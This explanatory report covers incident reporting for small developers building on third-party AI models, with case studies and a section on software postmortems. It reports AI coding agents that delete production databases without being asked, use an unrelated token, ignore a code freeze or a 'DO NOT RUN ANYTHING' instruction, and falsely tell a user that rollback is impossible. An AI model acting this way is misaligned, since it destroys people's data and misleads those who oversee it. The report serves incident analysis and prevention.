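# Incident reporting for small developers building on third-party AI models

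## What counts as an AI incident, and who is involved when a small developer has one?

Incident reporting is the practice of recording an event in which a system caused harm, or nearly did, and passing the record to people who can act on it. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have relied on it for decades, but the artificial intelligence (AI) industry started late. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that eight had reporting systems that went beyond independent databases. AI had mostly the databases, which depend on the public to report failures. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some reports, chiefly from companies that train the largest models or sell systems for high-risk uses.

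Much AI software comes from small developers. A small developer is a person or firm that builds or runs software on an AI model that another company trained and serves. Small developers usually have no safety or legal staff. When their software goes wrong, several companies may each have some of the information needed to explain why.

### The chain of parties

A hypothetical three-person company sells booking software to yoga studios and adds a support chatbot to its website. The chatbot uses a language model trained by another company, the model provider, which serves it through an API (an interface through which one program calls another). When a customer, in this case a studio owner, types a question, the company's code sends it to the provider with a page of instructions and some text from the help articles. The founders assembled the chatbot with a kit from an application vendor, a firm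 that sells a product built on a provider's model. A hosting company stores the help articles and customer records, and a payment service carries out refunds.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and replies that pass through its API, as far as contracts and privacy rules let it keep them; which version of the model ran | The model and its filters |
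| Application vendor | How its kit combines instructions, searches and model calls, often across many clients | The kit, including the model it calls by default |
| Host of tools and data | Every search, record change or payment that reaches its service | Access rights, limits and confirmation steps on that service |
| Small developer | Its own instructions and articles, its logs if it keeps any, and complaints | Instructions, articles, permissions and choice of model; it can also switch the chatbot off |
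| Customer | The reply, and what came of it | Whether to rely on the reply, and whether to complain |

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer they can get a refund that the company does not offer. The model provider may have a copy of the reply but usually cannot tell that it is false. The founders know it is false but cannot look inside the model to learn why it produced the reply, and only the customer knows that the reply cost them money.

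An investigator would want material from nearly all of these parties. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the useful evidence into activity logs, system documentation (with access to the system itself) and information about tools, such as the version running. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the deployer's logs may better explain how a tool affected an agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may give more insight into the effects of the tool itself. Some facts are unavailable to everyone involved. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that users can customise a system after its release, and that logs can be too thin, or lost, by the time anyone looks.

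Customers are a more important source of incident reports than their place at the end of the chain suggests. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single actor can see every sign of harm. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of production incidents, even though the services had automated monitors. A three-person company may have no monitors and rely entirely on the messages it receives.

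One firm can fill two of these roles. A model provider that sells its own coding agent is also an application vendor, and the booking company is also an application vendor to a yoga studio. The same model can also reach people by several routes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude, which people use on a website, through an API and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor.

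Official vocabularies divide these roles differently, and "provider" is the term most likely to mislead. The EU's AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name (European Commission, *Article 3*). Both the booking company and the firm that trained the model fit that definition. The Act also has a more specific term for the booking company, "downstream provider", because it integrates a model into a system. Since the company uses the chatbot in its own business, it is a "deployer" too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, has only two roles for these companies. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines the "developer" as whoever built or supplied the technology and the "deployer" as whoever put it to use,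 and a company can be both.

### Flaw, hazard, near miss, incident

A flaw is a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed. The booking company's chatbot has a flaw if it answers refund questions even when its search finds no article about refunds. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, such as the same flaw on a live website where customers take the chatbot's replies for company policy.

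An AI incident is an event in which an AI system played a part in actual harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a studio owner who has prepaid €600 for the year reads in an AI system's output that cancelling now will bring a refund, and begins to cancel. This is a near miss if the studio's accountant happens to check the contract and stops the cancellation. Without that check, the owner cancels, signs up with a competitor and loses the €600, which makes it an incident.

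Specialists define these terms differently. Wei and Heim describe a progression in which a hazard in the system becomes a "situation" once the system comes into contact with the outside world, and may then lead to an event. They call that event an incident whether it caused harm or only nearly did. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term. They treat "hazard" and "vulnerability" as synonyms, and note that safety engineers tend to say "hazard" while security professionals tend to say "vulnerability".

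### Three definitions and one false refund

The AI Incident Database has the widest of the three best-known definitions. It defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated in "harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment. The events are "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. To judge causation, Atherton and McGregor suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only or main cause. Submissions that describe a risk without a matching event go into a separate category, the "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that two years after the public launch, a backlog of these submissions had built up.

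The guide counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not. This rule limits the collection to events that came close to causing harm, but it also leaves out cases where a system's own safeguards worked, which a small developer would want to know about when deciding what safeguards to build.

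The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates actual from potential harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count as an AI incident any single event, or "series of events", in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
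- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that the harm only "could plausibly" follow. The OECD therefore counts near misses as hazards, while the database counts them as incidents. Perset and Aranda treat financial loss as harm to property and set no minimum amount.

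The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A copy of *Article 3* that marks the 2026 amendments shows no change to this definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) acknowledges that the Act does not define "incident" on its own or require reports of incidents that are not serious. The reporting duty explained in the guidance applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or score credit.

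The false refund comes out as follows.

| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply contains the false promise and nobody relies on it | Usually an issue or a product error | Hazard, if a loss was plausible | No |
| The company's own filter blocks the reply | Usually not near harm | Arguably a hazard | No |
| The owner starts to cancel and the accountant intervenes | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | No |
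| The owner cancels and loses €600 | Incident | Incident | No |

The owner's decision to cancel does not break the causal chain under any of the three. The Commission's draft gives similar examples of indirect harm, such as a doctor making a wrong diagnosis after an AI system has misread a scan. The refund stays out of the EU column because of how the model is used and the size of the loss. A support chatbot for bookings would not normally be a high-risk system. The draft's test for serious property damage considers whether a thing has become unusable for its purpose and whether the damage exceeds 5% of its purchase price, so it fits a broken machine far better than a missing refund. If the same model were used in a recruitment tool that rejected candidates by ethnicity, the result would match one of the Commission's examples of reportable infringements.

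The same draft names "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. The chatbot's reply would qualify, but it would have no legal consequence under this part of the Act. Much of what goes wrong at small developers is probably similar, more serious than a software bug but much less severe than a serious incident. Sidhu and colleagues find that the Californian and New York laws also leave the general term undefined and cover only a severe subset of incidents.

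### Four documents with four readers

Suppose the false promise reached forty studios before the founders noticed. The founders could write any of four documents about it, each often called an "incident report".

A status-page notice is a line or two, for customers who need a service now, on what is down and whether somebody is repairing it. A chatbot that gives false answers promptly is working by that measure, so the status page would probably have shown no problem throughout. The AI Incident Database covers nearly the opposite set of events. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude outages, even ones that thousands of users report, unless somebody can document a consequence beyond inconvenience.

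A public post-incident report comes afterwards and explains what happened, why, who was affected and what will change. Software teams call theirs a postmortem. The report's first readers are the forty studios, but other developers who run similar chatbots can also learn from it. Database editors can use it too, since a company's own disclosure is among their preferred kinds of source.

A confidential report to a learning body goes to analysts who have no power to punish. They compare it with reports from other firms and publish the patterns they find without names. In such a report, the founders could admit that they never tested the chatbot on refund questions, which they might hesitate to say on their website.

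A regulator that receives a notification can order changes. The Commission's draft gives four purposes for these notifications: early warning of harmful patterns, accountability of providers, timely corrective measures, and public trust through transparency.

Each audience for an incident report needs its own text. Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability because the two goals call for opposite designs. A firm that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes, so they suggest a separate system for each goal. All four documents can use the same timeline of events, but notifying a regulator does not inform customers, and a status page update does not help other developers learn from the incident.

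### One fault, a thousand applications

Other developers may have the same problem as the founders. Suppose the provider updates its model, and the model then invents a company policy in one of every 10,000 support conversations. If 1,000 small developers use the model and each has 2,000 conversations a month, there will be about 200 false policies in two million conversations each month. Roughly 180 of the 1,000 applications will produce at least one that month. If a quarter of the customers act on what they read, about 50 will lose something.

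Depending on what is counted, the month had one fault, 180 affected applications, 200 false replies or 50 harmed customers. The other 820 applications have the same hazard but have not yet produced a false reply. A typical developer encounters the problem once every five months and could reasonably take it for a fluke.

Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has settled when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm that one model causes across separate deployments. Paeth and colleagues call this difficulty "multiplicity" and note that in an application with millions of users, even a small rate of false output can affect thousands of people.

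The AI Incident Database partly addresses this with the "variant", a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. This category works well for one car model that repeatedly brakes without reason, but less well for chatbots that different companies build on the same model, because Atherton and McGregor define an AI system to include its interface, data, tools and workflow. By that definition the chatbots are arguably different systems, and an editor would have to use the looser "related incident" link. Often the editor will not know that the chatbots share a model, and the guide does not allow editors to guess.

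The OECD's phrase "series of events" could cover all 200 replies as a single incident, and Perset and Aranda accept that small incidents may add up to a serious one. In practice, the count depends on news coverage. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline that gathers news articles, compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and uses a language model to decide whether they belong together. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event. EU law has the concept of a "widespread infringement", but the part of it that adds up similar harms across three or more member states requires "the same operator", so it would not add up harms from a thousand small developers unless an authority treated the model provider as the one responsible.

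Security engineers faced a version of this problem earlier. Their Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each software vulnerability a single identifier, which everyone cites however many products contain it. An equivalent for AI would record each model fault once and link each company's event to it. The provider, which needs to know what to repair, could count faults, while a regulator or an insurer could count the people who lost money. Neither count would be a rate, and Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without knowing how much the systems were used. For example, 200 false replies would be a far lower rate in two million conversations than in two thousand.

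Linking the records depends on knowing the model's version, which small developers can easily omit. A model can change while its brand name stays the same, so two failures reported under the same name may have different causes. AI companies told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the location. Most of the twelve reporting systems the researchers surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

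## What do small companies publish today when an AI system fails?

When an AI system fails at a small company, the public learns about it mainly from what the founder or a supplier chooses to write, such as a social media post, a blog entry or a few messages in a support forum. A failure in April 2026 led to all three, after an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X the next day. The post had more than 6.8 million views by 29 April, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026).

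### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor whose agent can run commands as well as write code. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway hosted the PocketOS database. In this event PocketOS was a customer of an AI product. The agent helped it build its software but was not part of what the rental firms used.

The main source for these events is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. It encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password was not the one a service expected. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a Railway database's data, although nobody had asked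 it to delete anything.

To delete a volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that shows Railway that a request comes from an authorised user. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API. The agent sent the API a single request with the token, the operation's name ("volumeDelete") and a volume's identifier. The API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on, and its backups were deleted with it. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds.

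Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

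Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and called 23 April "the day before our incident". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, which collects three press reports on the case, also dates the deletion to 24 April. Some coverage, including Leib's, gives 25 April.

### Crane's post as an incident report

Crane wrote the post during the emergency, and it contains more usable detail than many companies would release. It names the model, the editor and the host. It also includes the command, with the token and most of the volume's identifier removed, so other Railway customers could see which operation to worry about. The post explains where the token came from and describes the specific harm to customers.

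In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer called sungkhum linked to the post and asked what Railway planned to change. Another customer replied that after reading the post they had added a second kind of backup to their own project.

The post is weaker on the events leading up to the deletion. Crane promises a "30-hour timeline" but gives no clock times, and does not say how many rental firms lost data. The post omits the instructions Crane's team gave the agent and any log of what the agent did before it sent the request, so a reader cannot tell how the agent got from a credential mismatch to a deletion, or where it found the production volume's identifier. Crane quotes Cursor's promises about "Destructive Guardrails" and about Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user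 approves. The post does not make clear whether PocketOS had either switched on.

Crane blames the two vendors, and Railway more than Cursor. The post ends with five changes that vendors should make before they connect AI agents to systems that can destroy data:

- a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself
- tokens limited to particular operations, environments and resources
- backups kept apart from the data they protect
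- published commitments on recovery
- safety limits enforced by software, since a model may not follow its written instructions

These demands are reasonable, but none of them applies to PocketOS itself. The company had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and its newest backup outside the deleted volume was three months old. Crane advises other Railway customers to check their tokens and keep another copy of their data, but does not say whether PocketOS will do the same. The post also mentions that the company had contacted lawyers, which may help explain why it covers the vendors' mistakes in so much more detail than PocketOS's own.

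### What went out of date within a week

Railway recovered the data that weekend. Cooper told Leib that the team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane confirmed the recovery and praised Cooper for stepping in as soon as he found out. This is hard to reconcile with Crane's original post, in which he wrote that he had contacted Cooper within ten minutes and quoted Cooper's reply ("That 1000% shouldn't be possible"). Crane also complained in the post that Cooper had not responded publicly. Neither man has said when Railway began trying to recover the data, which other customers would want to know.

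On 28 April, Railway published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab. That account and later notices from the company changed or qualified several of Crane's main points.

| Crane's post, 25 April | What Railway reported later |
|---|---|
| Three months of data are gone | Railway recovered the database |
| The backups went with the volume | The deletion made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site |
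| The API deletes a volume at once, with no way back | True on 24 April; Railway then added a 48-hour delay during which customers can undo the deletion |
| Every token has full power over the account | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious |

Crane announced the recovery in a separate post, so anyone who reads only a saved copy of the original will think the data is still lost.

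Abdelwahab also explains a difference between Railway's dashboard and its API that is not in Crane's post. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard, the website where they manage their projects, already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway (2025) had introduced this grace period the previous August, telling customers that a deleted volume "won't vanish instantly". For its first eight months, the grace period did not cover deletions through the API, which automated tools are most likely to use.

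Both sides are partly right about tokens. Abdelwahab lists three types, which cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and the PocketOS token was the broadest type. A project token would have limited what the agent could reach. But none of the three types is limited to a particular operation, so Crane could not have chosen a token that only managed domains.

Railway's post is a useful technical explanation, but also an advertisement. About half of it promotes Railway's own agent, its safety settings and its server for connecting AI tools. Railway says that on this server "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The post does not give the time of the deletion or the recovery, or mention that other customers had lost data through the same operation.

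Railway fixed this quickly. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the 48-hour delay and gave the deletion by an AI agent as the reason. Crane had asked for a confirmation step, but an agent can still delete a volume in one request. The owner now has two days to notice. Cooper told Leib that the improvements were in development before the incident, so Crane's post may have sped up the change without being its only cause.

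It is less clear which deletions the fix covers. Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours", meaning that Railway hides the data first and erases it later. On 18 June another customer, who was clearing out empty projects from the command line, deleted a live one with its database. Railway's support team replied in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026) that deletions through the command line or API were still immediate and permanent. The April fix may have covered single volumes but not whole projects, or the support team may have been working from old information. Railway closed the thread two days later, and the thread does not show whether the customer got the data back. The delay does seem to work for single volumes. In a later thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg complains that volumeDelete reported success while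 the volume stayed on the list, which is how a delayed deletion could look to a customer.

Crane's objection to the backups also still applies, at least according to Railway's documentation. In early December 2026, the *Backups* page still had the warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

### The same API call eleven days earlier

On 13 April, another Railway customer lost a production database through volumeDelete. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) explains that two volumes were attached to the same place in the customer's database service, which stopped it from starting. The customer tried to resolve the conflict by deleting one volume, but deleted the wrong one. They asked whether Railway had any copy from before 20:40 UTC that day.

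A Railway employee replied that volumeDelete was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. The employee also quoted a one-line warning from Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, where it appeared above the example for deleting a volume. Nobody posted again, and Railway's system later marked the thread as solved because of inactivity.

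The reply, posted eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, contained the most important fact about it. The support thread was public, but its title was about one customer's lost volume, and Crane had no reason to read it. Railway's staff knew about the gap and treated it as documented behaviour. No one used the thread to warn other customers, and the API was still deleting volumes immediately on 24 April.

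In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, davidmreed describes a related loss from earlier in 2026. An import went wrong in Terraform, a tool that sets up servers automatically from a written plan, and the tool deleted and recreated a service, along with its attached volume. Railway replied that it could not recover data from deletions that users had started, including those made through Terraform. The system marked this thread as solved too.

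Neither customer mentions AI. The one in April may have used a coding agent, but wrote "I deleted one of the volumes", and nothing in the thread suggests that an agent did it. An incident database that accepts only events involving an AI system would leave out both cases. Yet on 13 April, as on 24 April, one request could permanently delete a live database. Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the agent's request just like one from a person at the command line or from an automated script. Somebody looking for early signs of the PocketOS incident would have needed reports of ordinary software accidents as well as AI failures.

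The responses were also very different. PocketOS got its data back after a post that millions of people saw. On the public record, the Railway employee who answered the other customer through the normal support channel on 13 April said only that the deletion was permanent. The employee did not mention the disaster backups that Abdelwahab writes Railway keeps for every customer, whether or not they have set up their own. Railway may have followed up in private, or the backups may not have helped in that case.

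### When the vendor's own product misbehaves

Crane could blame two suppliers, but an application vendor whose own agent causes the damage has to explain its own product's failure, usually to customers it hopes to keep.

Replit, which sells a platform for building software with an AI agent, had to publicly address a failure of that agent in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, had been building an app with the agent for nine days when it deleted a database of executive contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, quotes a Fast Company article that gives the details. Before the deletion, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to stop making changes. He described the deletion in a series of angry posts on X.

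Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on 20 July, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and writing that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development. According to Fortune (2025), the remedies included automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback (a way to return a project to an earlier state) and a mode for planning with the agent without risking live code. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and, as NDTV reported, a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

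Replit responded faster and more frankly than many companies do, and Masad did not blame the customer. But the remedies came before the investigation. It made sense to start separating the databases immediately, because that would prevent the same damage whatever the cause. Separating them does not explain why the agent deleted anything during a code freeze, and Replit's promise of a postmortem suggests that it did not yet have a full answer.

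Replit followed up with a blog post. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation of databases was being tested and would reach all users within weeks. According to a summary by Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, the post named Lemkin's case and presented the changes as product improvements, including a checkpoint system and an agent that was better at consulting documentation. Like Railway's post, it combined an account of a failure with news about features.

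Even accounts of the recovery differ. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credited Replit. Lemkin himself, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, wrote simply that "the rollback did work". A short postmortem with times and system names would have settled the matter.

Cursor said much less about a failure in December 2025. According to Crane, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. It deleted files and terminated running processes. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". This admission is useful because it points to a fault in Cursor's software and not only to the model. Crane's description should carry less weight than a report from Cursor, though, because Crane is an angry customer making a case against the company.

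In a later case involving Railway, one of its engineers admitted testing AI agents on Primcloud, a competing host, as Waqas (2026) reported in November in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*. Primcloud's founder says that the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network. No data was lost. Unlike in the other cases, an employee had chosen to run the agents against another company's service, but disclosure also depended on an outsider noticing and an insider admitting what had happened.

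| Event | Who gave the account | Cause given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Crane, a customer of Cursor and Railway, on X | An agent that broke its rules and an API with no confirmation step | Three months of data lost, later recovered |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway, the host, on its blog | A token with too much access and an old API route with no delay | 48-hour delay added |
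| Railway customer, 13 April 2026 | The customer and a Railway employee, in a support thread | The customer chose the wrong volume; the API had no delay | No recovery shown in the thread |
| Replit, July 2025 | Lemkin and Masad on X, then Replit's blog | The agent could reach the production database during development | Data recovered; databases separated |
| Cursor, December 2025 | A Cursor employee, as quoted by Crane | A bug in Plan Mode | Files deleted; Crane mentions no fix |
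| Primcloud, November 2026 | A Railway engineer and Primcloud's founder | An engineer's test of AI agents | No data lost |

Most of these accounts explain how the damage was possible better than they explain why the agent acted as it did. This is understandable, because Railway can inspect its own API and Replit its own databases, and both can fix the problems they find. Crane asked the agent itself to explain why it had acted that way.

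### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the reply as a "written confession", describing it as "the agent on the record, in writing". In the reply, the agent claimed that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked whether the volume was shared with other environments, had not read Railway's documentation and had broken every principle it was given.

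The reply is model output, not a log of what caused the deletion. A language model generates text in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it. When the model answered Crane, that text would normally have included the agent's instructions, its commands and their results, and Crane's question about the lost database. The model generated a plausible answer from that text. It had no record of the earlier computation that produced the deletion request, so it could not look up the reason. A different model, given the same conversation, could have written a similar confession to something it had not done.

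Parts of the reply may still be true, and some are easy to check. Crane's messages would show whether anyone asked for a deletion, and a log of the session would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. The claim about guessing is harder to check, because a list of commands does not show the assumptions behind them. Any notes the agent generated before it sent the request would be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, although they could be incomplete too.

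One of the claims looks doubtful even without a log. The agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" as one it had broken. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and the request that deleted the volume was not a git command. The deletion arguably fell within the rule's purpose but not its wording. If the model failed to follow a clear rule, adding more rules may not help much, but if no rule clearly covered the action, PocketOS or Cursor could fill that gap in the instructions. Crane's conclusion that written instructions should never be the only safeguard holds in either case.

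The tone of the reply can also mislead. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that a chatbot cannot really confess and that nobody should expect it to divide the blame accurately after a major mistake. Futurism considers Crane's account "not wholly reliable" because it relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. These are journalists' judgments, not experimental findings, but they are consistent with how the reply was produced.

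A user who believes such statements might give up on data that can still be recovered. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin discovered that both claims were false when he tried the rollback. The Stack criticised him for believing the model in the first place.

An agent's explanation can also seem more credible as other people repeat it. Leib quoted the confession at length. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something unrelated. Railway could see that a request had arrived with a valid token, but the request would not have included the agent's reasons. This part of Railway's account therefore seems to be based on Crane's, and adds no independent evidence about the agent.

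Similar stories have continued to appear. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. Other developers cannot learn from an agent's apology which permission to remove.

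For PocketOS, the most useful missing evidence would be the session log, which could show what the agent read, which commands it ran before the deletion and whether Cursor asked anyone for approval. Crane published the confession without the log. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

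## What does the software postmortem offer, and where does it fall short?

The postmortem that Replit promised Lemkin is a standard document in software operations. Its best-known form comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's approach of having software engineers keep large online services running. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book on SRE, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up work meant to prevent a repeat.

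### From trigger to review

A team decides before anything goes wrong which events will require a postmortem. Google lists these common triggers:

- downtime or poor service that users notice, beyond a set threshold
- any loss of data
- a rescue by the engineer on call, such as undoing a release
- a repair that takes longer than a set time
- a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person had to discover the problem

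Anyone with a stake in the event can also request a postmortem. Under these rules, PocketOS and Replit would both have had to write one, however quickly the data was restored.

The team then fills in a template. Google's *Example Postmortem* describes a fictional outage at a search engine for Shakespeare's works after a newly discovered sonnet draws crowds to the site.

| Field | Entry in Google's example |
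|---|---|
| Title, date, authors, status | Incident 465, 21 October 2015, three authors, action items in progress |
| Summary | Search was down for 66 minutes |
| Impact | About 1.21 billion lost queries, no lost revenue |
| Root causes | Very high load, combined with a resource leak that occurred when a search term was not in the collection |
| Trigger | A sudden increase in traffic |
| Resolution | Engineers diverted traffic, added capacity, updated the index and fixed the leak |
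| Detection | Automated monitoring alerted the engineer on call |
| Action items | Nine tasks, each with a type, an owner and a status |
| Lessons learned | What went well, what went wrong, where the team got lucky |
| Timeline | Entries from 14:51 to 16:30, often a minute or two apart |
| Supporting information | A link to the monitoring data |

The template separates the trigger from the root causes because the leak had existed all along and did little harm until traffic surged. The entry on luck covers near misses. In a PocketOS postmortem, it could have included the disaster backups that Railway turned out to have.

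Google's later workbook has another chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, which compares a bad and a good postmortem for one real accident. Google's maintenance software was supposed to erase the disks of one rack of servers that was being retired. When engineers ran it a second time, the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it erased the disks of every machine of that kind worldwide. As at PocketOS, one automated request did far more than anyone intended, although Google had enough spare capacity that few users noticed.

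The bad postmortem appeared four months after the incident. Its action items used vague words such as "improve", and one proposed to make humans "less error-prone". The good one was ready within a week of the incident's end. Each of its action items had an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable result, such as an alert when more than a certain percentage of machines disappears.

Senior engineers review the draft postmortem to check whether the team saved the important data, assessed the full impact and looked deeply enough for causes. The team then shares the document widely inside the company, without any details that could identify a user. The workbook suggests sharing it "perhaps even with your customers", so the document is mainly internal and a public version is optional.

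### Why postmortems avoid blame

Google wants its postmortems to be blameless, which means the writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google's reasons are that people who fear punishment hide problems, and that a company can change its systems more reliably than it can change people. In the Shakespeare example, the timeline includes somebody's tenfold error in calculating how much capacity to add, but not the person's name.

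A blameless account of the PocketOS deletion would explain that Railway's set-up process made the broadest token easy to create and that the agent could read the file containing it, rather than call Crane careless for leaving it there. Each repair would still have a named owner.

Google credits its postmortem culture with reducing outages but gives no figures. The practice also depends on the writers sharing an employer that can promise not to punish them. Crane, Cursor and Railway had no such arrangement, and Crane was already talking to lawyers. Staff size matters too, since the Shakespeare example involves five engineers and the booking company has only three people. Google says, however, that a team can start with a very basic procedure.

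### What thousands of published reports show

Courtney Nash, a researcher who studies how large software systems fail, created the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) to collect the incident reports that companies publish on their own websites. It opened in 2021 with 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. A year later, when Nash (2022) gave the talk *Rethinking Reliability*, it had almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations, so most of the new reports must have come from companies already in the database. The reports range from social media posts and status-page notices to full postmortems. USENIX, an association for computing professionals, cautions that they are not necessarily unbiased or complete.

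Many companies judge their reliability by mean time to resolve (MTTR), the average length of an incident. Nash argues that this number is close to useless because most incidents are short and a few are extremely long. If nine incidents last one hour each and a tenth lasts 116 hours, the average is 12.5 hours, which is far from the length of any of them. The 116-hour figure comes from a real VOID entry about an update to one company's logs, which did not much worry the company.

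Nash tested MTTR on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, repeating an experiment by a Google engineer. The simulation split the incidents in half, shortened those in one half and compared the averages. In about a third of the runs, the shortened half still had the longer average. Nash also found no correlation between an incident's length and its severity, except for tiny ones at two companies. The PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, fits this finding.

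About a quarter of the early reports included a root cause analysis. ITOps Times presented this as a shortcoming ("only one-quarter"), but Nash told Duo, in *Peering Into the VOID for Better Data*, that she would like the share to fall further. In her slides for *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022), she explains that the term "root cause" gives investigators an artificial place to stop and can lead to blame. An investigator at PocketOS could stop at the agent's guess, the token's permissions, the API's missing delay or the three-month-old backup. All four are true answers, but each would lead to a different repair. Google's template has room for several root causes, so its practice is closer to Nash's view than the term suggests.

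Nash found only seven reports of near misses among the first 1,800 or so. She recommends one from GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. Its engineers discovered that a test certificate had ended up in the live system and expired, and that they had lost the key needed to replace it. Existing connections still worked, but any interruption would have made the servers reject new ones. GitLab fixed the problem before it caused an outage, and still published an account of it.

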